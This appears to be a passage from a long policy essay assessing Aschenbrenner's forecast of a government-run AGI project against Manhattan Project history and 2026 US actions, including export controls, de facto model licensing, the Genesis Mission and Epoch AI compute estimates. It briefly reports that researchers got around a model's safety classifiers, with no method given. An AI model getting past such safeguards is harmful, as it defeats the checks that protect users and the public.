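Situational Awareness uses the B-29 differently, to reassure readers about civilian life after a takeover. Boeing built the bomber for the military, went on to the B-47 and B-52, and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Civilian nuclear power likewise followed the bomb. Aschenbrenner expected companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence in the same way once the danger had passed. But the B-29 and the chain reaction were military projects first, while AI was already a mass-market product when he wrote. Neither precedent covers taking a technology back from people who already use it.

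Aschenbrenner's model for relations with allies was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. He wanted a similar agreement with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. Other states would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Quebec Agreement is a weaker precedent than he suggested. Congress did not know about it, and in 1946 passed an atomic energy law that ended cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

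### Four reasons for state control

Aschenbrenner gave four main reasons why the government would have to run the effort, and some need the wartime analogy much more than others.

The security argument in *Situational Awareness* hardly needs the Manhattan Project analogy, because it depends on what Chinese spies can do and what companies can do to stop them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could withstand Chinese intelligence working at full strength, and that thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the model itself. Protecting the weights would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms for classified material and physical guards at the data centres. He thought security alone was nearly enough to require a government project. The Manhattan Project is weak support for that view, since Soviet spies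 infiltrated it. A government can also vet staff and guard buildings without directing the research, as it does for defence contractors.

Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and does not depend on the wartime analogy. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, a chief executive should no more control it than a nuclear arsenal, and might even use it to overthrow the government. He called this a Burkean argument, since courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, while the special governance structures of the AI labs collapsed at their first test. The case is strong against leaving such a weapon with a company but weaker for handing it to whoever is president. He wrote that the government was necessary "regardless of the Administration", which supporters of either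 party may find hard to accept after losing an election.

Aschenbrenner's main safety worry was that competing labs might rush through an intelligence explosion, so he argued that someone needed the authority to give up part of the American lead in exchange for time to fix problems. He thought regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week, and that the work would be "more like fighting a war". This comparison was about pace, and he didn't use the history of the 1940s as evidence for it. He also admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

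*Situational Awareness* relies on the wartime analogy most when it argues from international stability. It calls for the government project to beat the authoritarian powers, much as fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and to put the economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of chips. Afterwards the United States would enforce a non-proliferation regime. This argument assumes that, as with the bomb, a short lead in AI can be decisive and the leader can keep others from acquiring the technology. If either assumption is wrong, most of this argument for the project fails.

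### A prediction that also urges

Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but he titled one part of the chapter "Why The Project is the only way" and wrote near the end that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better". *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reasonably concluded that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

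Aschenbrenner can consistently predict a government project and want one, but his case for starting it early depends on the prediction. If a project is certain to come, two extra years to improve security and prepare officials are obviously worth having. But if the chance is only 50%, campaigning for an early start also makes a project more likely, so he would have to show that a project is better than the alternatives. He gave regulation, the main alternative, about two paragraphs. Starting early would also mean doing so before the consensus and frightening demonstrations that he says are needed to persuade Washington to act.

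### Contractors and the Senate

He did not want to copy the Manhattan Project exactly. In a footnote, he calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Private production had some precedent, since DuPont and Union Carbide ran wartime plants. The main difference is that the government owned those plants and their output, whereas the companies in his consortium would later sell civilian versions of the product.

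In another footnote, Aschenbrenner noted that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, which is largely right, although a handful of members of Congress knew by 1945. He suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. That would make the project more accountable and almost certainly slower, since Groves owed much of his speed to secrecy. In any case, nobody could hide trillions of dollars in a discretionary fund as Roosevelt hid the early bomb money, so the arguments would start with the first appropriation. Aschenbrenner was counting on wartime speed under more scrutiny than Groves ever faced, and the wartime record cannot show that this is possible.

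### A bomb or a supply of electricity

One reply accepts Aschenbrenner's predictions of enormous investment and AGI, and agrees that AGI will matter militarily, but denies that the government must therefore take over its development. It argues that every tank and missile depends on electricity, but the government never ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, steel or the internet. The government buys these from mostly private industries and protects only the last few steps of making a weapon. Someone who knows how jet engines work still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. On this view, nuclear weapons are an exception because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. AI is more like electricity, since a model needs tools, data and context to be militarily useful, and the armed forces already know how to keep those secret.

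The reply is right that military importance doesn't make a government takeover "inevitable", since many technologies have mattered to armies without one. Whether AI resembles electricity is harder to say, and a June 2026 release gives evidence both ways. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic released Fable to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests.

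The bomber becomes a weapon through its secret final steps, but Fable's dangerous ability is already in the general product, and the final step adds classifiers to restrain it. A thief who stole the weights could presumably leave the classifiers behind, so Aschenbrenner has the stronger argument on this point.

However, a single project might not be able to keep such abilities to itself for long. When Anthropic examined a set of flaws that someone had found using Fable, several less capable models found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The flaws were routine, so this does not mean that Moonshot had matched Mythos. By contrast, uranium-235 took enormous plants to produce, and no cheaper version followed a few months later.

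The war also provides a precedent for controlling a general input, though Aschenbrenner did not use it. In 1942 the government decided who got steel without taking over the steel companies. A government that came to see AI as an essential input could likewise ration access to it and leave the labs in private hands.

### What Washington did in 2026

The frightening demonstration came roughly when predicted, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's response. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials wanted what they called an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of testing before release, according to The Next Web, but the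 White House scrapped it in May.

On 2 June, President Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, which a legal analysis in Just Security argued the administration could not have imposed without statutory authority.

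Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The models had been released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The order gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

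OpenAI met similar pressure. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it could not launch the model broadly until the administration gave its go-ahead in July. Lee (2026) took this as a sign that Anthropic had not been a special case in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. By mid-July officials were choosing which companies got early access to new models, according to two people quoted in the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

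The Pentagon had meanwhile been in a dispute with Anthropic since February. The company had a $200 million defence contract and wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, and then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts Claude out of defence work. In August a federal judge in California found one such designation illegal. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which rests on a different law.

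### A project or regulation?

A government that runs a project decides what to build and usually pays for it, while a regulator leaves development to companies and decides what they may release. The table compares the main parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast with the situation in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration | Yes: the hacking abilities of Mythos |
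| Close involvement of security agencies | Yes: classified tests and early access to models |
| Leading labs merge | No |
| Congress appropriates trillions | No: private companies are paying |
| Researchers move to a secure site | No |
| A coalition of democracies builds AI together | No |

So far this is regulation. Critics from different political camps call it de facto licensing, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the pro-technology Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Nobody has put public money into a state-led AI project, though an advisory commission to Congress recommended one in 2024. The closest thing to joint work is Anthropic's promise, made when the controls ended, to assign staff to work beside government evaluators and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. The staff and compute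 are for checking and securing models, and Anthropic still decides what to train.

The Pentagon case is the hardest to fit into the forecast. The department's worry resembled Aschenbrenner's point about the chain of command. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorized national-security functions. But the department responded by expelling one of the leading labs from defence work, which is at odds with assembling a national team. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was closer to the forecast. Fortune called it "a sort of soft nationalization", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but officials chose the supply-chain label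 instead.

The export controls also count against his view that regulation must be slow, since officials acted within three days of the release. But the controls were poorly targeted, according to Anthropic, which is hardly neutral. It said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit that had come out of Fable. A wartime-style project could make the same kind of mistake, because Groves had the same freedom to act fast without explaining himself.

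Relations with allies have moved away from the Quebec model. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June. By September the White House wanted an American review before the institute tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on the grounds that "they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

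Public ownership became a political issue in 2026, mostly for reasons that do not appear in Aschenbrenner's chapter. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and that Trump was open to taking government stakes. Both politicians talked about giving the public part of the gains. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) also based its case on public benefit. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) came closer to Aschenbrenner by calling AI a weapon of mass destruction, but its aim was more to take AI away from "oligarchs" than to win a race.

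Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed. He deserves credit for expecting the security agencies to step in around now, which they did under an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone. The bolder part of his forecast would need different evidence, such as public money for training runs, rival labs pooling their researchers, or officials deciding what the next model should be.

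## Official calls and detailed proposals for an American AI project

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress start one. The commission is a bipartisan panel of twelve that advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The project was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved.

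### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched people would meet the first description but not the second, which comes close to superintelligence, so the programme's managers could not tell from this wording when they had finished. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had a clearer goal because a test could show whether the bomb exploded.

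The recommendation called for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money to spend on leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, and companies hesitate to build plants for a customer who may be gone next year. Longer contracts would give them some of the assurance that guaranteed orders provided during the war. The recommendation also called for the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings that officials can attach to orders under the Defense Production Act.

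DX ratings work like the War Production Board's priority ratings and have the same weakness. They move a buyer up the queue for a turbine without increasing the number of turbines produced. The "ecosystem" covers much of what the electronics and power industries sell, and a top rating is less useful when more orders carry it, as the board had found by 1943. American officials also cannot reorder the queue at TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

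The commissioners borrowed the Manhattan Project's name and wartime procurement methods. They did not ask for government-owned plants, a single commander or secrecy, and they set no budget or timetable. Their proposal is close to the loosest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which the AI labs become defence contractors. Epoch AI later estimated how much compute a programme the size of the Manhattan Project could buy.

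The commissioners offered little evidence that AI needs such a programme. Their report mentions AGI only in the recommendations. The scientists who pressed Roosevelt to build a bomb feared that Germany had a head start, but the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes the United States as ahead of China. The commissioners found that the United States led in total compute, cloud services and AI models, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. They cited estimates that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips and at least one or two years behind in generative AI.

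A country may well spend money to keep a lead, and the commissioners had reasons to worry about this one. For example, Chinese companies were getting round export controls by renting restricted chips through cloud services. But the obvious remedy for that is tighter controls, which the commissioners recommended separately. They also blamed some of China's difficulties on "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system", but did not explain why the state-directed American programme proposed at the start of the chapter would avoid them.

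In the commissioners' defence, they received classified briefings and may have known more than they could publish. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek also released R1, a model closer to the best American ones than the chapter had suggested. A closer rival strengthens the case for urgency, but it doesn't show that the Manhattan Project is the right precedent to follow. Congress has not created the programme.

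### Data centres on old nuclear sites

Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon took up the comparison. "The global race for AI dominance is the next Manhattan Project," he said on 3 April 2025, quoted in Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) announced the accompanying policy of putting data centres and new power plants on the department's own land. When the department selected sites that July, Wright called it "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project" in its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*.

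Wright was using the phrase loosely. Companies racing each other have no common budget and no single leader in Groves's role, and leasing them land doesn't create either. But his department has an unusually good reason to make the comparison, because it inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants, including Los Alamos, one of the 16 sites.

In 1942 the government took land for its own factories, whereas in 2026 it is offering surplus land to companies for theirs. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop a $100 billion data-centre complex with its own gas power station at Paducah, Kentucky, where a government plant enriched uranium during the Cold War, according to the Associated Press story *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The Department of Energy had announced a similar project in March at its old enrichment plant in Portsmouth,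 Ohio.

Private investors are paying for the Paducah project. Its cost is not far below $120 billion, the equivalent today of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, although Brookfield will presumably spread the spending over several years. The government is contributing the land, but the investors would bear most of the loss if the site stood idle. Under the wartime Defense Plant Corporation, the government would have borne the loss on an idle factory.

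The programme is running late. The department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and data centres to be operating by the end of 2027, according to E&E News' *DOE unveils plan to build data centers on federal land*, but it did not choose Brookfield until July 2026. That month it also picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina for a data centre with 2 GW of its own power, as World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported.

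In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy was not accepting the private proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge and had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky. Groves, by contrast, moved to acquire the Oak Ridge site within two days of taking charge of the Manhattan Project.

Leasing federal land to data-centre companies may still be a good idea, and the case for it does not depend on the Manhattan Project analogy. Axios noted that the leasing plan began with an order President Biden signed at the end of his term, before Wright attached the slogan to it.

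### The Genesis Mission

In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November, President Trump called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison covers urgency and ambition but not cost, secrecy or command. The order also correctly credits the Manhattan Project with helping to found the Energy Department and its national laboratories. That history helps explain why the department runs the mission.

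The order aims to apply AI to science and does not mention AGI. It requires the Energy Department to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific datasets, specialized AI models and robotic laboratories. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and until late August 2026 to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

The order set no budget and came amid large cuts to federal research grants, as Scientific American pointed out. Seven of its clauses make the work depend on whatever money Congress appropriates.

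The first awards came within three weeks. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported $320 million for AI projects, largely at the national laboratories. By mid-2026 the department had invited bids for another $294 million. Most of the money came from its ordinary annual budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

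For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the Genesis Mission. The House signalled that it would refuse, and the Senate had not decided when the analysis appeared. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, said that Congress had to appropriate more for research and establish the mission in law for it to last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

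In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described much larger commitments, from more than 15 agencies. Officials did not separate new money from existing budgets. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.017% of GDP, or one twenty-fourth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. It is less than 1% of what Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in the United States this year.

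In October the Department of Energy added $159 million for 12 larger projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That brought the first year's total to 297 projects. "Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for AI used in science, and the projects are far from superintelligence in the usual sense. One will simulate a fusion machine, and another will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

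AI companies have contributed $2.4 billion in tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission, about four times what the department had awarded or put out to competition by mid-2026. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. DuPont, by comparison, worked on the atomic bomb for a token fee of one dollar, but the government covered its costs.

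Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, placed Genesis in a tradition of great American achievements "born of national mobilizations". The IFP analysis countered that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26. Those 26 goals came largely from work already under way at the laboratories. The list the White House published in July was just as varied, ranging from childhood cancer to parts for nuclear weapons.

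The Office of Scientific Research and Development, with its dozens of programmes, is a better wartime precedent for Genesis. Unlike a mobilization, Genesis has not yet redirected much money. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil rejected reports that the department was diverting other research funds to Genesis. If those reports were right, Genesis would be a little more like a mobilization, but other scientists would lose funding.

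The case for Genesis rests on the government's data, instruments and laboratories, and does not depend on the wartime analogy. The Biden administration proposed a similar AI-for-science effort on the same basis, but it never got past planning. Genesis's stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. If it fails, that will not be evidence against a Manhattan Project for AGI, because nobody has tried one.

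### Three designs from outside government

Three proposals describe in more detail how a national effort would work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, focuses on protecting the effort from China. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for copying the Apollo programme. Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, uses war production as the model in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in the Hamiltonian Journal.

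| Proposal | What it takes from the war | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | Secure sites, counterintelligence, disruption of enemy projects | Freedom from outside oversight |
| Chessen and Martell | Spending of about 0.4% of GDP | Secrecy, military command, a single weapon |
| Pham | Industry executives in charge, government finance and orders, a planned end | Rationing, bans on civilian goods, government-owned plants |

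### Guarding a project

Harris and Harris started from the calls for a project, including the commission's and Aschenbrenner's, and asked what one would need to succeed. Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 people, including lab executives, intelligence professionals, special-forces operators and data-centre builders. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all leading American labs. They wrote, "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." If they are right, the commission's programme would pay companies to make discoveries that China could steal.

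That conclusion is hard to check because many of the informants are anonymous and the published version is partly redacted. The published version does cite some public cases, including an engineer who took AI secrets from Google and Chinese hackers who targeted OpenAI's staff. These cases justify better security because they show that spies are trying and sometimes succeed, but they don't show that China has infiltrated every lab.

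Harris and Harris worried about equipment because Chinese factories make key parts for American data centres, and an adversary could use many of these parts for surveillance or sabotage. Moving this production and Taiwan's chip-making to the United States would take years, so they wanted a new data centre designed for security from the start. They thought the government might have to start building a gigawatt-scale site within months.

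Harris and Harris's best argument is that officials won't pay for expensive security until they believe superintelligence is coming, and by then it may be too late to add it, because redesigning chips and replacing supply chains takes time. This argument depends on lead times, which engineers can estimate without a wartime analogy. It also supports doing the security work before anyone decides on a national project, and Harris and Harris recommended steps that the government could take without such a project.

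They also worried about insiders, noting that many researchers at the leading labs are Chinese nationals and that Beijing pressures people with family or money in China. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this concern because it depended on refugees from enemy countries, including Fermi, who was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942. One of its most damaging spies, Klaus Fuchs, was born in Germany, but two others, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York. Careful vetting would have protected the project better than a rule about nationality.

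The most aggressive part of the design would tie the project to intelligence operations that disrupt rival projects. This also has a wartime precedent, the 1943 raid in which Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant that made heavy water for German nuclear research. But Britain and Germany were already at war, whereas a peacetime attack on a Chinese AI project could start a war, a danger that opponents of any AI race emphasize.

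Harris and Harris differed from Groves most clearly on oversight. They wanted safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked, and an "offramp" that would eventually bring its benefits to ordinary Americans. They also accepted that people might be unable to control superintelligence at all, and wanted the project to test its control methods before deciding which abilities to build.

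The study covers security in far more detail than ownership or funding, which get about a page each out of 62. The ownership options it raises range from nationalizing the labs to hiring them as contractors. Its security recommendations do not depend on the comparison with the atomic bomb project. The case for a single national project is weaker because it assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage to whoever gets it first.

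### Apollo instead

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, agreed with the commission that the United States needed to lead in AGI, but they thought Apollo was a better precedent than the commission's choice, the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon, while Apollo was a public, civilian program that produced guidance and propulsion technology with both military and peaceful uses. They expected AGI to be useful in many fields, so they thought the country that spread it through its economy would gain more than the country that invented it first.

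They wrote that both programmes consumed about 0.4% of GDP "annually", equivalent to $100 billion today, but that percentage is right only for each programme's most expensive year. The comparison still serves their purpose because it shows that a government can spend on this scale with or without secrecy.

Their first argument against the Manhattan model was that a secret military AGI project might make the public distrust AI. They pointed out that nuclear power has, by their count, killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet lost public support because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. Their claim is plausible, but the example is weaker evidence for it than they suggested. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident and very large cost overruns also held nuclear power back, and neither came from wartime secrecy.

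Their second argument is that a race to build data centres and power plants would favour China. They cited Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and an annual expansion of power generation five times that of the United States. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win by building the most. However, their own programme includes heavy investment in electricity, especially nuclear fission, so it would enter the United States in much the same contest, and Apollo does not help the country build reactors faster than China.

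The programme has seven parts. The most original would help small businesses adopt AI through something like the agricultural extension offices that bring new methods to American farmers. Others would fund work on safety and security, and research that companies neglect, including alternatives to the dominant AI designs in case China finds a better one. The government would also build up national datasets, support uses such as health care and education, and conduct diplomacy with China to avoid a military race.

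This list is sensible but doesn't much resemble Apollo. President Kennedy gave NASA one destination and a deadline, and NASA stopped going to the Moon in 1972. Spreading AI through small businesses and schools has no comparable endpoint. Apollo was also a race against a communist rival, which makes it an odd model for anyone hoping to avoid another race. The objection that Genesis had too many goals for its chosen precedent also applies here.

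Most of the seven parts do not depend on the analogy, because each has its own justification. It is less clear that they belong in one enormous programme. Chessen and Martell argued that narrow initiatives would not change the whole economy, but the extension offices they admired developed over decades without a moonshot. Their essay is most convincing as conditional advice. If the government starts a large AGI project, it can run it in public under civilian control, as NASA did. Genesis has already gone some way in that direction, although officials compared it to the Manhattan Project as well as Apollo, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*.

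### War production without the war powers

Pham criticized Genesis for a different reason, saying that a platform for government laboratories can't organize private industry or build power lines. He noted that new data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and cited estimates that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion worldwide by 2030. He argued that no single company can get transmission lines built and nuclear plants licensed across several jurisdictions.

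He proposes a National AGI Consortium with a federal charter and a board on which private companies hold the majority. It would coordinate permits, grid connections and shared compute, and keep any one firm from monopolizing federal support. It would also fund research that no company has enough reason to pay for alone, such as tests of whether AI systems behave as intended. Members would match federal money, which they would receive as they met milestones. The consortium could not sell its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

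Pham based this on three precedents. The War Production Board put executives in charge of mobilization. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, funds risky research by outside contractors under managers who stay only a few years. From the late 1980s, when Japan was winning the chip market, SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen American chip companies, split its $200 million annual budget equally with the government.

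He credited the War Production Board with more than 190,000 aircraft in under four years. That figure is too low, since American factories built about 230,000 from 1942 to 1944 alone. He also wrote that the board had converted about 90% of American manufacturing to war production by 1944, which looks much too high because factories were still supplying civilians with food, clothing and medicine.

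The bigger problem is that Pham's proposal copied the board's use of business executives but not its powers. The consortium could ask a state regulator to approve a power line sooner, but it could not require the regulator to do so. Pham presented war production as a partnership in which private firms kept "ownership and operational autonomy". Yet the federal government paid for most of the new plant, rationed metals and stopped the production of civilian cars. Although Roosevelt did not seize General Motors, as Pham noted, he did send soldiers to seize the retailer Montgomery Ward in 1944 over a labour dispute.

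In practice, the consortium is a larger SEMATECH, and SEMATECH is a more useful precedent for it than the war. Competing companies cooperated on shared problems in peacetime, and SEMATECH's board decided in 1994 to give up federal money. Pham attributed the American chip industry's recovery directly to SEMATECH. That probably gives SEMATECH too much credit, because a trade agreement with Japan and competition from South Korean memory makers were also changing the market. SEMATECH was also much smaller than the proposed consortium. The government spent about $870 million on it over the whole partnership, less than 1% of the cost of the Paducah campus.

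Pham anticipated three objections. He answered the libertarian worry that officials would pick the wrong companies by saying that the consortium would only improve the conditions in which companies compete. He told conservatives who point to the slow and costly CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, that better design could avoid its mistakes. He took most seriously the danger that companies would capture the programme for their own benefit, and relied on audits, competitive bidding and the five-year limit to prevent it.

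The five-year limit may be weaker than Pham hoped. The War Production Board closed in November 1945 because the war had ended, but a race for AGI may have no agreed end. Pham also wanted to build lasting political support for the consortium by spreading its benefits among states with data centres and power lines, districts with defence contractors, and research universities. He compared this coalition to the one that kept American tariffs and railway grants alive for two generations. Members of Congress from those places would then vote every five years on whether to end a programme designed to benefit their constituents.

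## Epoch AI's estimate of what Manhattan or Apollo spending would buy

The commissioners who asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" did not say what it should cost or how much compute it should buy. Eight months later, Berg and Ho (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated both in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. This run would be about 500 times larger than the one for Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and 10,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4.

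Berg and Ho were neither predicting such a project nor recommending one. They assumed that money and political support would be ample, and asked what chips and electricity would then allow. Their "AI Manhattan Project" has three features:

1. The US government starts it.
2. It consolidates the AI resources of private companies, such as their chips.
3. Total investment in compute reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

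The estimate leaves open how secret the project would be, but the Manhattan Project's secrecy would be hard to copy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calls the Manhattan analogy "somewhat inapt" because anyone with satellite images can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment.

### From a budget to a training run

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Berg and Ho based their main calculation on 0.8%, or $244 billion, the share of GDP that NASA's whole budget reached at its peak in the 1960s. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo itself at 0.4%, so $122 billion is arguably the right budget for both programmes.

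Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, and that a dollar spent on H100 chips buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. It also assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year, so three years of equal spending would buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much as the first year alone. All the chips would then train one model for 100 days. That length is realistic, since GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The chips would run at 40% of their theoretical speed (their utilization) and use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed compared with 16-bit ones.

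| Step | NASA's peak share | Manhattan Project's peak share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244 billion | $122 billion |
| Hardware per year, at 80% | $195 billion | $98 billion |
| Three years of hardware, in first-year value | $779 billion | $389 billion |
| Operations per second, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.9 × 10²² |
| FLOP in 100 days at full speed | 14.8 × 10²⁸ | 7.4 × 10²⁸ |
| At 40% utilization | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.0 × 10²⁸ |
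| With 8-bit numbers | 12 × 10²⁸ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |

The Apollo budget therefore buys a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The Manhattan budget buys half of that, about 150 times Grok 3. The gap between them amounts to only about five months of growth, because the compute used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Chip performance per dollar has also risen faster than Berg and Ho assumed, by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate the Apollo budget buys 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

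Both columns overstate the historical programmes' spending, because neither programme spent at its peak rate for three years running. The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, while three years at its 1944 rate would have cost $2.7 billion. The schedule is also tight. Three years from July 2025 end in mid-2028, so a training run can finish by the end of 2027 only if 2025 counts as a full year of spending. Every chip must also be in place by late September 2027.

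### Pooling the chips that companies buy anyway

Berg and Ho reached a similar result with a second calculation that assumes no new public money. They estimated from Nvidia's revenue that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and that on existing trends companies would spend another $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the country would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. They calculated that these could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. This looks too high, because at the 40% utilization used in the first calculation the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to their headline figure.

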